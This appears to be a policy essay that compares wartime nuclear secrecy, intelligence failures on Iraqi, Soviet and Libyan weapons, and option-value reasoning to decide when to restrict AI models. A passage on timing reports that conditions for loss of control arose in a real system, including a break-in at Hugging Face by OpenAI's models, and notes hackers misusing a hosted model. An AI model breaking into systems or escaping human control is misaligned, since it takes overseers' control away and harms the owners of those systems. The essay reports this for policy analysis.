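Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had already begun organising a more systematic review. On his own initiative, he wrote to journal editors asking them to send papers on fission to his committee before publication. The members circulated the papers by post, released the harmless ones and sent the sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. Breit planned to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. Within a few weeks, his committee controlled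 all American publication on fission. When researchers at the University of California discovered plutonium that December, the *Physical Review* withheld their letters until after the war (Inference, 2021).

Secrecy also kept information from friends. In 1940, the British were following the lead of French scientists who had escaped to England and preferred heavy water to graphite. Fermi's figure could have changed their minds, but he had not published it. In the spring of 1940, the chairman of the uranium committee even told Roosevelt's contact with the scientists that Szilard and Fermi should not attend a meeting on their own research because the subject was secret. The contact objected, and both men attended.

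### The graphite question

The strongest claim for the effect of secrecy concerns Fermi's measurement of how readily graphite absorbs neutrons. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The two main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare, heavier kind of hydrogen. The Germans gave up on graphite and never obtained enough heavy water. Weart thought in 1976 that publishing Fermi's measurement might have changed the course of the war, because German experiments had wrongly suggested that carbon absorbed too many neutrons.

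Physicists measure neutron absorption in millibarns, and a lower number is better for a chain reaction. Fermi's figure for pure carbon was 3.0. In January 1941, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured 9.2 for the purest graphite that German industry made in quantity. To find how much of this came from impurities, they burned some graphite and tested the ash, which accounted for only 1.7. They attributed the remaining 7.5 to carbon itself. A German colleague had calculated that a chain reaction was impossible above 7.8.

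Bothe had missed boron, which absorbs neutrons extremely well and had partly escaped as vapour when the graphite burned. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) recalculated the wartime results with modern data.

| Graphite | Wartime figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| German, Siemens | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| American, ordinary commercial | 6.7 | 5.5 |
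| American, Speer, from unusually pure coke | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| American, specially purified, 1942 | 5.0 | 4.1 |

Pure carbon absorbs about 3.2 by the same method. The German graphite contained about seven boron atoms per million, which added roughly 4.3, more than the carbon itself absorbed. Bothe was therefore largely right about the graphite he could get, though wrong about carbon. Park and colleagues argue that Germany abandoned graphite mainly because it lacked the materials to make it pure enough. Imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, had stopped in January 1940, and the steel industry badly needed the coke that Germany made from coal.

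The Germans also found out about the boron without Fermi's help, when Wilhelm Hanle reported it in April 1941. The German army's review of February 1942 acknowledged the impurities but called purer carbon "practically impossible" to produce. Publication would therefore have corrected a mistake that Hanle corrected anyway, and it would not have given the Germans better coke.

Seeing the figure in the spring of 1940 might still have helped the Germans. They could have started looking for purer graphite before the war made materials scarcer, and a Siemens manager claimed in 1947 that his company could have supplied a small quantity in 1940. But a small quantity would not have been enough for a reactor. The Americans wanted 250 tons for theirs, and they nearly gave up on graphite before they found an exceptionally pure coke in Pennsylvania. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite* makes Weart's suggestion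 look unlikely, though its evidence can't rule out a smaller delay.

Katja Grace examined the whole secrecy effort in a 2015 case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone. She added that this may not have made much difference, because the project was far behind in the end for unrelated reasons. Wellerstein told Grace that the campaign had modest success and that its most important result was the system of review, which grew into the government's wartime secrecy.

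### What the silence gave away

The disappearance of papers could also alert a rival. In early 1942, Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron, searched foreign journals for responses to his work. He found none, and he noticed that the leading American and British nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

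Flyorov was right, and he reached his conclusion using only a library. The effect of his letter is less clear, because Soviet spies had already reported on the British project in 1941. The lack of published fission research added to what Soviet leaders knew, but it probably did not prompt their programme by itself.

The same silence does not seem to have alarmed the Germans much. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013), a post on Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data, describes conversations among captured German scientists after the war. Walther Gerlach, an administrator of their project, apparently expressed surprise that they had known nothing of the American preparations. German scientists had thought a bomb would be extremely difficult to build and that anyone else was very unlikely to succeed, which may have made them less inclined to see missing papers as significant.

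Secrecy therefore hid the content of the research better than its existence. Breit's committee could have reduced the risk by letting more harmless fission papers through, but its members would have had to judge correctly which papers were harmless, and the Berkeley authors had misjudged this.

### What the Alsos mission found

American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. In June, Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Restricted Data points out that Compton had no access to intelligence on German work. He assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own and had started earlier. A German threat also supported his case for speeding up the American project, although his fear appears to have been genuine.

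By then the German army had reviewed its uranium research, decided it would not affect the war soon enough, and handed it to a civilian ministry. The two countries made opposite decisions at similar points in their research.

The British concluded by the end of 1943 that the German project was not making progress. They had a spy in German scientific publishing, they could easily follow Heisenberg's movements, and they saw no sign of the huge factories that a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, agreed in January 1944 that a German weapon was unlikely. But he would not treat that conclusion as final, because Germany had uranium and its scientists had shown an early interest.

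Groves had also sent scientists and intelligence officers into Europe behind the advancing armies, on a mission code-named Alsos. In Paris they questioned Joliot-Curie, who had refused to delay publication five years earlier. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, he told them he believed the Germans had "made little progress". In November 1944, the mission reached Strasbourg, where German nuclear scientists had worked at the university. After reading their papers, Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time.

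Goudsmit and Groves were fully convinced that Germany had no atomic bomb only in the spring of 1945, when the Allies had captured the remaining laboratories and scientists. Heisenberg's group had built its last experimental reactor in a village in southern Germany, but it never sustained a chain reaction, which Fermi's graphite reactor had done in December 1942. The Germans had run a modest research project and never tried to produce a weapon on an industrial scale.

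### Whether the precaution was reasonable

The feared German bomb did not exist, but that does not make Szilard's 1939 request unreasonable, because nobody could have known then what Goudsmit found in 1944. By the standards set out at the start, Szilard had a named adversary in the broadest sense, part of a traced route to harm, and Fermi's guess of 10%. After 3 March, he also had a test result showing that fission released neutrons, but he still had no evidence of a programme.

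The delay he asked for would also do little harm, since a paper could be published later with its original date but could not be withdrawn once published. The main drawbacks were slower research, lost recognition for young physicists and the risk that someone outside the agreement would publish first. A 10% chance of a chain reaction, with Hitler preparing for war, seems enough to justify asking for a few months' delay.

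The sceptics also had good reasons for doubt. Fermi, Bohr and the French expected a bomb to need tons of natural uranium, and they were right that such a bomb would not work. No one showed until 1940 that a small amount of separated uranium might be enough, or that reactors could make plutonium. Szilard was right about the danger before anyone knew how a workable bomb could be made. If fission had released too few neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, he would have had the same reasons for caution in February 1939 but would have been wrong.

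By 1944, the fear of a German bomb justified much less than it had before. It had helped to start a project that eventually cost $2 billion, five times the estimate of late 1942. The British had already reported that the threat was probably not serious, but Groves could always say that nobody had proved there was no German bomb. Restricted Data observes that the possibility was so unacceptable that it could justify nearly anything. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos when it became clear that there was no race with Germany. The secrecy also lasted, although its founders had expected it to be temporary, according to Wellerstein, and even military planners had expected most of it to end soon after the war.

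### Where the comparison is weak

MIRI commissioned Grace's study partly to find lessons for highly advanced AI. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) draws on the study to compare Szilard's efforts with work on AI risk. It identifies several similarities, including a new kind of danger, little initial concern among leading scientists, and few chances to learn from feedback. These similarities are relevant to the difficulty of acting early on a forecast, but much less relevant to whether a restriction would work.

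Szilard had to persuade perhaps a few dozen scientists, many of whom knew each other, and a handful of journal editors. No company was selling anything based on fission, so nobody lost a service when scientists stopped publishing. Even so, his plan failed in peacetime. Breit succeeded in June 1940, as France was falling. The physicist Ernest Lawrence told him he would have opposed such censorship six months earlier. Ord (2022) recommends treating the history of the bomb as an account of somebody else's journey in a nearby land, not as a map.

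The closest thing to a commercial interest in 1939 was the French hope of developing nuclear power, which Joliot-Curie's group gave as one of its reasons for refusing to delay publication.

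## What intelligence got wrong about Iraqi and Soviet weapons programmes

The Americans who raced to build an atomic bomb overestimated a German project that was making little progress. Intelligence agencies have also made the opposite mistake, overlooking large weapons programmes for years in Iraq before 1991 and in the Soviet Union before 1989. In 2002 they made specific claims about Iraq on very little evidence, and most of the claims were wrong. Waiting for specific evidence about an adversary before imposing an export control means relying on these agencies to find the evidence in time and interpret it correctly.

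### Iraq before 1991

Iraq started a formal programme to enrich uranium soon after it went to war with Iran in 1980. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the kind that a bomb needs, and enrichment raises that share. Iraqi scientists tried several methods, including large electromagnets like those the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. They also worked on gas centrifuges, which separate the lighter atoms by spinning uranium gas at high speed in cylinders called rotors. By 1990 they had built four centrifuges, two of them with foreign help.

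Iraq's nuclear programme needed machine tools, electronics and special materials, many of which also had ordinary industrial uses. Between 1985 and 1990, the US Commerce Department approved 771 licences for dual-use exports to Iraq, worth about $1.5 billion. Companies didn't ship everything on those licences, and most of the goods probably had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Britain licensed machine tools made by Matrix Churchill, an Iraqi-owned company in Coventry, although some officials knew that Iraq would use them to make munitions. Western governments therefore approved exports only partly out of ignorance. They also wanted trade and preferred Iraq to Iran.

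In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. They put the date that late because they had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons programme, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, part of an official review published in 2005.

After the Gulf War, defectors and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) revealed how wrong the intelligence agencies had been. In June 1991, inspectors photographed trucks carrying away parts of electromagnets used to enrich uranium while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq then admitted to a large enrichment programme. The intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had been "much closer to a weapon than virtually anyone expected". Even with inspectors in the country, Iraq hid much of its centrifuge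 work for four more years, until Hussein Kamil, who had run its military industries, defected in 1995.

### The controls that followed

In December 1990, President George H. W. Bush announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which produced the American catch-all rules on goods for weapons programmes. The inspectors found the electromagnets six months later, so the hidden nuclear programme can't have been the original reason. Officials already knew that one adversary, Iraq, had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population, and that Western companies had sold it some of the equipment and ingredients. They also knew that a buyer could build a weapons plant from goods that were on no export control list, and the catch-all rules covered such goods.

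The nuclear discovery had a more direct effect on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries formed after India's nuclear test in 1974. Its original list covered items made especially for nuclear work, such as reactors, but Iraq had bought many things that weren't on the list. In 1992 the members agreed on a second list, of more than 60 dual-use items, including precise machine tools and strong, light materials. They also agreed to refuse exports that posed an unacceptable risk of diversion to a nuclear weapons programme. BIS later used the same standard in its military end-use rules. The members tell one another about refusals, so that a buyer can't just go to another supplier.

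An official who receives an application for a listed machine tool has to ask who wants it and why, even if no intelligence agency has heard of the buyer, so the list makes up for some of what the agencies miss. The catch-all rules help less, because they depend on somebody noticing the real purpose, and Iraq had used front companies and plausible cover stories. Neither control would necessarily have caught the German engineers who secretly helped Iraq with its centrifuge designs.

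### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no routine inspections. At about the same time, Soviet leaders greatly expanded their programme. Alongside the existing military laboratories, they created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites. Scientists worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases, and tried to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. One plant in Kazakhstan could have produced hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in wartime.

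Western governments suspected for years that the Soviet Union was secretly developing biological weapons. In April 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980, and Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found this plausible. From 1984 the Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention.

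The administration had less success accusing the Soviet Union of supplying a toxin weapon known as "yellow rain" to its allies in South East Asia. Meselson and other scientists found that many of the supposed samples were bee droppings. This gave outsiders a reason to doubt the administration's stronger accusation too, although the evidence for the two was separate.

In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He revealed that Biopreparat, a civilian network, was a major part of the weapons programme, and that the programme was far larger than Western governments had realised. American and British officials protested privately in 1990 and visited several sites in January 1991, but their hosts concealed as much as they could. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. In 1994, Meselson and his colleagues showed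 that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had been, on a single day, in a narrow zone downwind of the military laboratory.

Whether officials lacked the evidence they needed about the Soviet biological weapons programme depends on which kind of specific evidence was necessary. By 1980 they had identified the adversary and knew of a suspicious outbreak. But they did not learn the scale of the programme or the role of Biopreparat until about 15 years after Biopreparat was created, and then only because Pasechnik defected. A Western company selling a fermenter to his institute in 1985 could have checked the buyer carefully and found a real medical research centre.

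### The aluminium tubes

In an October 2002 estimate, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons and had probably stockpiled up to 500 tons of chemical weapons. All three judgements were wrong. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion of March 2003, found that the nuclear programme had essentially ended in 1991.

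The judgement about Iraq's nuclear programme was based mainly on aluminium tubes. In March 2001, US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a strong alloy, 7075-T6, and they obtained samples from a shipment seized abroad. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought the tubes were for centrifuge rotors. The Energy Department, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were more probably for Iraq's 81-millimetre rockets. In August 2001, the department published the dimensions of the tubes in Iraq's existing rockets, which were identical to those of the tubes Iraq was trying to buy.

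The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, whose experts specialise in conventional weapons, disagreed and said that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. This made the CIA more confident. Two of the centre's analysts later said they had not known the dimensions of the Iraqi rockets. In September 2002, a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency rejected the request because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

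The table compares the CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency's case with what the WMD Commission found.

| Evidence | The two agencies' reading | What the commission found |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | Suggested nuclear use | Fourteen other countries had used it in rockets, and Iraq had declared such a use in 1996 |
| Narrow manufacturing tolerances | Too demanding for rockets | Looser than in Iraq's earlier centrifuges; inexperienced engineers often ask for too much precision |
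| Price of up to $17.50 a tube | A sign of high priority | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27, without the narrow tolerances |
| Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets | A cover story | True, as far as the Iraq Survey Group could tell |

Every agency agreed that the tubes could have worked in a centrifuge, but they would not have worked well. Oak Ridge National Laboratory calculated that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 such centrifuges to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. Iraq was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, and the Energy Department noted that no country secretly seeking a bomb had ever run so many. The CIA replied that Iraq would build what it could and had never built a better design without foreign experts. That was a reasonable answer to the objection that the tubes suited centrifuges poorly, but it did not make it less likely that they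 were for rockets.

A purchase is weak evidence of a weapons programme if it is almost as likely without the programme. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that Iraq is rebuilding its nuclear programme at 60%. Iraq makes rockets either way, and there is a 30% chance that it orders aluminium tubes for them. If it also has a nuclear programme, there is an independent 10% chance that it orders the tubes for centrifuges, which brings the chance of an order to 37%. An order should then raise the analyst's 60% to only about 65%. If the analyst wrongly puts the chance of an order for rockets at 2%, the order would raise it to about 90%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a mistake about rockets could turn an ambiguous purchase into what the 2002 US intelligence estimate called "compelling evidence".

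The Energy Department was right about the tubes but wrongly concluded from other signs, such as magnet purchases and Iraq's efforts to bring its nuclear scientists back together, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from that conclusion, and it still allowed that Iraq might be making a limited effort.

IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002. In March 2003, shortly before the invasion, their director, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that there was no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. The Senate Intelligence Committee in July 2004 and the WMD Commission in 2005 both found that the estimate was wrong to say that the tubes exceeded the requirements for non-nuclear uses. The Iraq Survey Group found some inconsistencies, such as Iraq's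 use of lower-quality tubes in its rockets just before the war, but attributed them mostly to bureaucracy and to engineers' fear of their superiors.

The intelligence failure of 1991 helped to cause the one in 2002. Analysts worried that they "may again be facing a surprise similar to the one in 1991", and they knew that Iraq was good at hiding things. They therefore read contradictory evidence as further deception, and almost nothing could have changed their minds. The commission thought it reasonable to suspect that Iraq still had weapons, but unreasonable to demand proof that it had none. It also found that political pressure had not changed the analysts' judgements, but the Arms Control Association reports that administration officials played down the dissents when making their case in public.

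The claim about the tubes was unusually specific by the standards set out at the start. It named an adversary, a physical item, a use and a level of confidence ("moderate" for the nuclear judgement). One wrong estimate at moderate confidence doesn't prove that the confidence was too high. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among about 2,000 national security officials, makes the same point about a general who loses a battle after giving himself a 70% chance of winning. The faults were in the analysis, and reviewers could identify them without knowing how often such estimates fail.

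The evidence about the aluminium tubes was enough to justify stopping the shipment but far too weak to be a main argument for an invasion. High-strength aluminium tubes wider than 75 millimetres are on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 list, so an exporting country had grounds to stop the shipment whether Iraq wanted them for rockets or centrifuges. If the CIA was wrong, stopping it meant a lost sale and a delay to some rockets.

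### Libya in 2003

Intelligence about Libya was better. British and American agencies had penetrated a smuggling network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who sold centrifuge technology. In October 2003, they tracked a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, the BBC China, and had it diverted to an Italian port, where officials removed the parts. Libya had been in secret talks with the two governments since March. In December it announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and it let inspectors in.

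The agencies had very specific evidence, since they knew the seller, the goods, the ship and the destination. They also obtained it in time, because Libya was still far from enriching uranium on a useful scale. Historians disagree over how much the seizure influenced Libya's decision, as opposed to sanctions or the invasion of Iraq.

A. Q. Khan began selling centrifuge technology in the late 1980s, and his customers included Iran and North Korea. Alexander Bollfrass, a nuclear security researcher, notes in Good Authority that British and American intelligence had watched Khan since he began buying equipment for Pakistan, yet underestimated Pakistan's progress.

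### How often the estimates are wrong

These cases are famous mostly because the estimates were badly wrong, so they show that misses and false alarms happen but not how often. Friedman (2014), in *Assessing Estimative Accuracy*, points out that American intelligence agencies had never systematically measured their own accuracy. Investigations of notorious failures can't fill this gap, because estimates that turn out to be right don't prompt inquiries.

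Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, checked nearly 200 assessments in declassified American estimates from 1957 to 1966 of whether particular countries were seeking nuclear weapons or would seek them. Close to 80% were correct. The counts below follow from the percentages in the *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*.

| Period | Said the country would seek weapons | Of these, wrong | Said it would not | Of these, wrong |
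|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 32 | 18 | 11 | 4 |
| 1960–66 | 51 | 8 | 105 | 13 |

In the 1950s, analysts raised false alarms about allies such as West Germany, Japan and Canada. They wrongly suspected countries that did not want weapons in 18 of 25 assessments before 1960, but in only 8 of 100 after. They did not get better at identifying countries that were seeking weapons or would later do so, missing them in 4 of 18 assessments in the first period and 13 of 56 in the second, a little under a quarter both times.

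Miller attributes the overall improvement to learning from early failures. New spy satellites are a less likely explanation, because they mostly photographed countries other than the ones for which the estimates improved. The analysts' confidence also became more reliable. Events they treated as certain happened only 43% of the time in 1957 and 1958, compared with 94% from 1960 to 1966.

These rates are rough. West Germany and Japan account for a fifth of the assessments, so a lasting misjudgement about one country counts several times. Miller also left out about a fifth of all the assessments because they used words such as "could" or "might", which no outcome can contradict. An official deciding on a licence may receive an assessment worded this way.

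Bollfrass's results are more favourable to the agencies. Using archives in several countries, he calculates that American and British estimates of nuclear programmes were right well over 90% of the time, while the continental European ones he examined were wrong about half the time. When few countries have programmes, an agency can be accurate overall and still miss many of them. If five countries out of 100 are building weapons, an agency that says none are will be right 95% of the time and miss all five. Bollfrass also finds that since the 1960s underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates, which makes Iraq in 2002 a major exception.

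Other researchers have found errors in both directions without such a strong pattern. *Misunderestimation* (2006) reports that American analysts overestimated the progress of some countries and underestimated that of others. The studies cover different periods and ask different questions. Miller studied only intentions, and predicting that a country will someday want a bomb is harder than estimating how much equipment it has.

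Bollfrass's *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* compares what American, British and West German agencies believed about the nuclear programmes of India and Argentina. The agencies usually described existing equipment accurately, but they were much worse at judging what the governments intended to do with it, and collecting more information about intentions did not reliably help. Neither the Americans nor the British warned of India's 1974 nuclear test. Both had assumed that India would not use plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A later American review found that analysts had paid little attention to the few reports that pointed to a test.

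The record on nuclear programmes probably overstates how well intelligence agencies detect other weapons programmes. Enriching uranium or making plutonium usually takes large, unusual buildings, whereas Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, could hide among ordinary medical factories. A foreign intelligence service that uses an AI model to look for software flaws may need only a few computers and either an account or a copy of the weights. Nobody has a comparable record of how well agencies detect this kind of use.

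Bollfrass also reports in Good Authority that assessments were typically less accurate for programmes that relied heavily on imports, although one might expect international purchases to leave a trail. This is a difficulty for export controls, because those are the programmes they are best placed to slow. Assessments tended to be better where IAEA inspections were stricter, even when the inspectors were only checking declared sites, because their presence made secret work harder to hide.

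## The cost of waiting for evidence and the cost of acting early

Western governments took about 15 years to learn what Biopreparat was doing, so a control that depended on that knowledge would have come far too late. But the CIA's mistake about Iraq's aluminium tubes shows that officials can also act on a threat that doesn't exist. Officials considering a restriction on an AI model therefore have to decide when to act as well as whether to, usually before they know which mistake is more likely.

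### Why the timing is difficult

The technology policy scholar David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can't easily predict a technology's effects until it is widely used, but by then they depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. He recommended small steps and flexible designs that limit the damage from mistakes, so that people could learn before they were committed, rather than a ban on new technologies until they were proved safe. A hosted model fits this advice fairly well because the provider can change or withdraw it, but published weights do not fit it at all.

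*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a similar problem the "evidence dilemma". The best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect, and major laws usually take years. Policymakers who act too early may choose measures that don't work or do harm, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so they don't say how to resolve the dilemma.

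New evidence can also make expert assessments out of date in less time than a government usually takes to draft a rule. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control, using evidence published before December 2025. In September, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a United Nations scientific panel on AI, said that the conditions for a loss of control had come together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory". Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reports that the panel was particularly concerned with the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

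### The value of keeping an option open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, gave economists a way to put a value on waiting. They considered wild land that could be developed now or later but never restored once developed. An owner who expects to learn more about the land's value has reason to be more cautious about developing it.

Suppose that developing a valley would earn $10 million. Preserving it has a 30% chance of being worth $20 million and a 70% chance of being worth $4 million, which averages $8.8 million. An owner who had to choose today would develop. But if a study will reveal the value of preservation next year, the owner can wait and develop only if that value is $4 million. That plan is worth $13 million on average (30% of $20 million plus 70% of $10 million).

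The extra $3 million is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. If the delay costs $1 million, the net gain from waiting is $2 million. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains that environmental economists and investment theorists have used "option value" for these two different quantities, the value of learning and the net gain.

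For AI models, the argument favours whichever step can be undone. Officials can later lift a temporary ban on publishing weights, or stop sales of a hosted model. But the OECD notes that policy costs can also be irreversible, and a French hospital that replaced its American supplier after June 2026 might not come back. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Irreversibility* (2010) that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time only runs forward. Officials therefore have to ask which choices they would lose by acting and which by waiting, not just whether a harm can be undone.

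How long governments should wait for evidence also depends on how fast they can learn. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes an exercise on a planner who must decide how much to cut emissions before knowing how strongly the climate will respond. Waiting can be best if the planner learns quickly and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better if learning is slow and the climate may soon pass a tipping point. A laboratory can test an AI model in days or weeks, while intelligence about a hidden programme, such as a defector's account, may take years to obtain. Copies of published weights spread almost at once. Delaying a decision for a test is therefore much easier to defend than delaying it for such intelligence.

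*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) distinguishes between learning by waiting, which delays a technology's benefits, and learning by doing, which risks irreversibly expanding a dangerous technology. Anthropic discovered the GTG-1002 hackers because they used its product, and an early ban would have prevented both the misuse and the discovery. In related work described in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Koh and Sanguanmoo show that an adjustable speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee, regardless of how people learn about the dangers. For an AI model, this might mean giving access to a few vetted customers and adding more as evidence comes in.

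### When a control pays for itself

A control is worth having if the loss it is expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

p × e × L > C × T

- p is the chance of a serious attempt to cause harm while the control would be in force.
- L is the loss from such an attempt without the control.
- e is the share of that loss the control would prevent.
- C is the monthly cost of the control, and T is the number of months it lasts.

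The share e includes only marginal risk. For example, if attackers could cause half the loss with freely available models, and the control keeps out 80% of attackers, e is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

Suppose, using invented values, that L is $100 billion, e is 0.4, C is $1 billion a month and T is six months. The control costs $6 billion whether or not an attempt is coming, and prevents $40 billion of losses if one is. It breaks even when p is 6 ÷ 40, or 15%.

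Doubling the monthly cost, halving the loss, or halving the share prevented each doubles the break-even probability to 30%. If the loss is $200 billion, the break-even probability falls to 7.5%. If the loss is less than $15 billion, the control isn't worth its cost even if an attack is certain.

Working backwards like this means officials don't have to know p exactly. They can leave the model unrestricted if they believe p is between 2% and 8%, and restrict it if they believe p is between 25% and 50%. If their range runs from 5% to 40%, the calculation doesn't settle the decision, but it shows that they need to work out whether p is above or below the threshold.

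### Waiting three months for intelligence

Now suppose the intelligence agencies will report in three months. If an adversary has a programme that will lead to an attempt, the agencies detect it 60% of the time. If there is no programme, they raise a false alarm 5% of the time. Officials who wait will impose the control only after an alarm. The control will then last for the remaining three months, cost $3 billion and prevent half as much harm, or $20 billion.

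The value of waiting, in billions of dollars, follows in three steps:

1. The chance of an alarm is 0.6p for a real programme plus 0.05 × (1 − p) for a false alarm, which comes to 0.05 + 0.55p.
2. The expected benefit is 0.6p × 20 = 12p, because only the true alarms prevent anything.
3. The expected cost is 3 × (0.05 + 0.55p) = 0.15 + 1.65p, because officials pay for the control after every alarm.

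Waiting is therefore worth 10.35p − 0.15, and acting at once is worth 40p − 6. The two are equal when p is 5.85 ÷ 29.65, or about 20%.

| Chance of a serious attempt | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −$5.2 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 10% | −$2.0 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 15% | $0 | $1.4 billion |
| 20% | $2.0 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 25% | $4.0 billion | $2.4 billion |

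Between 15% and 20%, acting at once is better than never acting, but waiting is better still.

This depends on being able to cut off access later. If somebody has published or stolen the weights by the time the agencies report, a later control prevents nothing, so acting at once is better whenever p is above 15%. In this example, the ability to act later raises the required probability by only about five percentage points.

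An alarm would not prove that the programme exists. If p starts at 10%, an alarm raises it to 57%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 4.5%. If p starts at 2%, an alarm raises it only to about 20%, so four alarms in five are false. Even then, the later control would be worth imposing, though only narrowly, because 20% is above the 15% break-even.

The next table changes one input at a time and gives the probability above which acting at once beats waiting.

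| Change | Acting at once is better above |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Agencies detect 90% of programmes | 24% |
| Agencies detect 30% of programmes | 17% |
| False alarms rise to 20% | 18% |
| Only a quarter of the benefit remains after three months | 16% |
| Loss is $200 billion | 10% |
| Loss is $50 billion | 37% |

Better intelligence makes waiting more attractive, but the size of the loss affects the threshold much more. Increasing the agencies' detection rate from 30% to 90% raises the threshold by seven points. People who disagree about whether to wait for intelligence may therefore really disagree about how much damage an attack would do, or how much of it the control would prevent.

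### Acting first and reviewing later

The comparison so far understates the value of acting early, because it assumes that officials who act at once keep the control for six months whatever the agencies report. Suppose instead that they impose it immediately but lift it after three months unless there is an alarm. The first three months cost $3 billion and prevent an expected $20p billion in harm, which is worthwhile when p is above 15%. The next three months are worth $(10.35p − 0.15) billion, the same as if they had waited. Acting at once is then better than waiting when p is above 15%, even for a hosted model.

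The case for a short control is stronger when a developer is about to publish weights, because after publication it would be too late to withhold them. Holding the weights back for three months and then deciding has a total value of 30.35p − 3.15. This is better than publishing immediately when p is above about 10%.

Sunstein recommends something similar in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). When a harm would be irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. Here the option is three months of control, which costs $3 billion.

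The losses from this option stay that low only if officials lift the control on time. Lutnick withdrew his order against Anthropic after 18 days, but BIS took 18 months to remove its entry for model weights after it stopped enforcing that entry. If a three-month control usually lasts six months, the threshold for a hosted model goes back to about 20%.

### What the calculation leaves out

The largest gap in the evidence is the value of p. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of disaster from highly advanced AI because no past data exist to calibrate predictions. There is more evidence about espionage, since state-backed hackers have already misused a hosted model. But that evidence makes some attempt almost certain, and most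 attempts would cost far less than $100 billion. Counting smaller attacks as "serious" increases p and reduces L, so officials have to choose both figures for the same kind of attack. Otherwise, an advocate could justify almost any control by combining the probability of a minor intrusion with the cost of a catastrophe.

A restriction may also damage customers' trust in the supplier. If this causes a one-off loss of $3 billion as soon as the control begins, the break-even against doing nothing rises from 15% to 22.5%, and acting at once beats waiting only above about 28%. Lifting the control early doesn't recover the loss, so a quick review is less of a safeguard than it seemed. Foreign politicians' reactions to the June 2026 order suggest that the loss is real, but nobody has a good estimate of its size.

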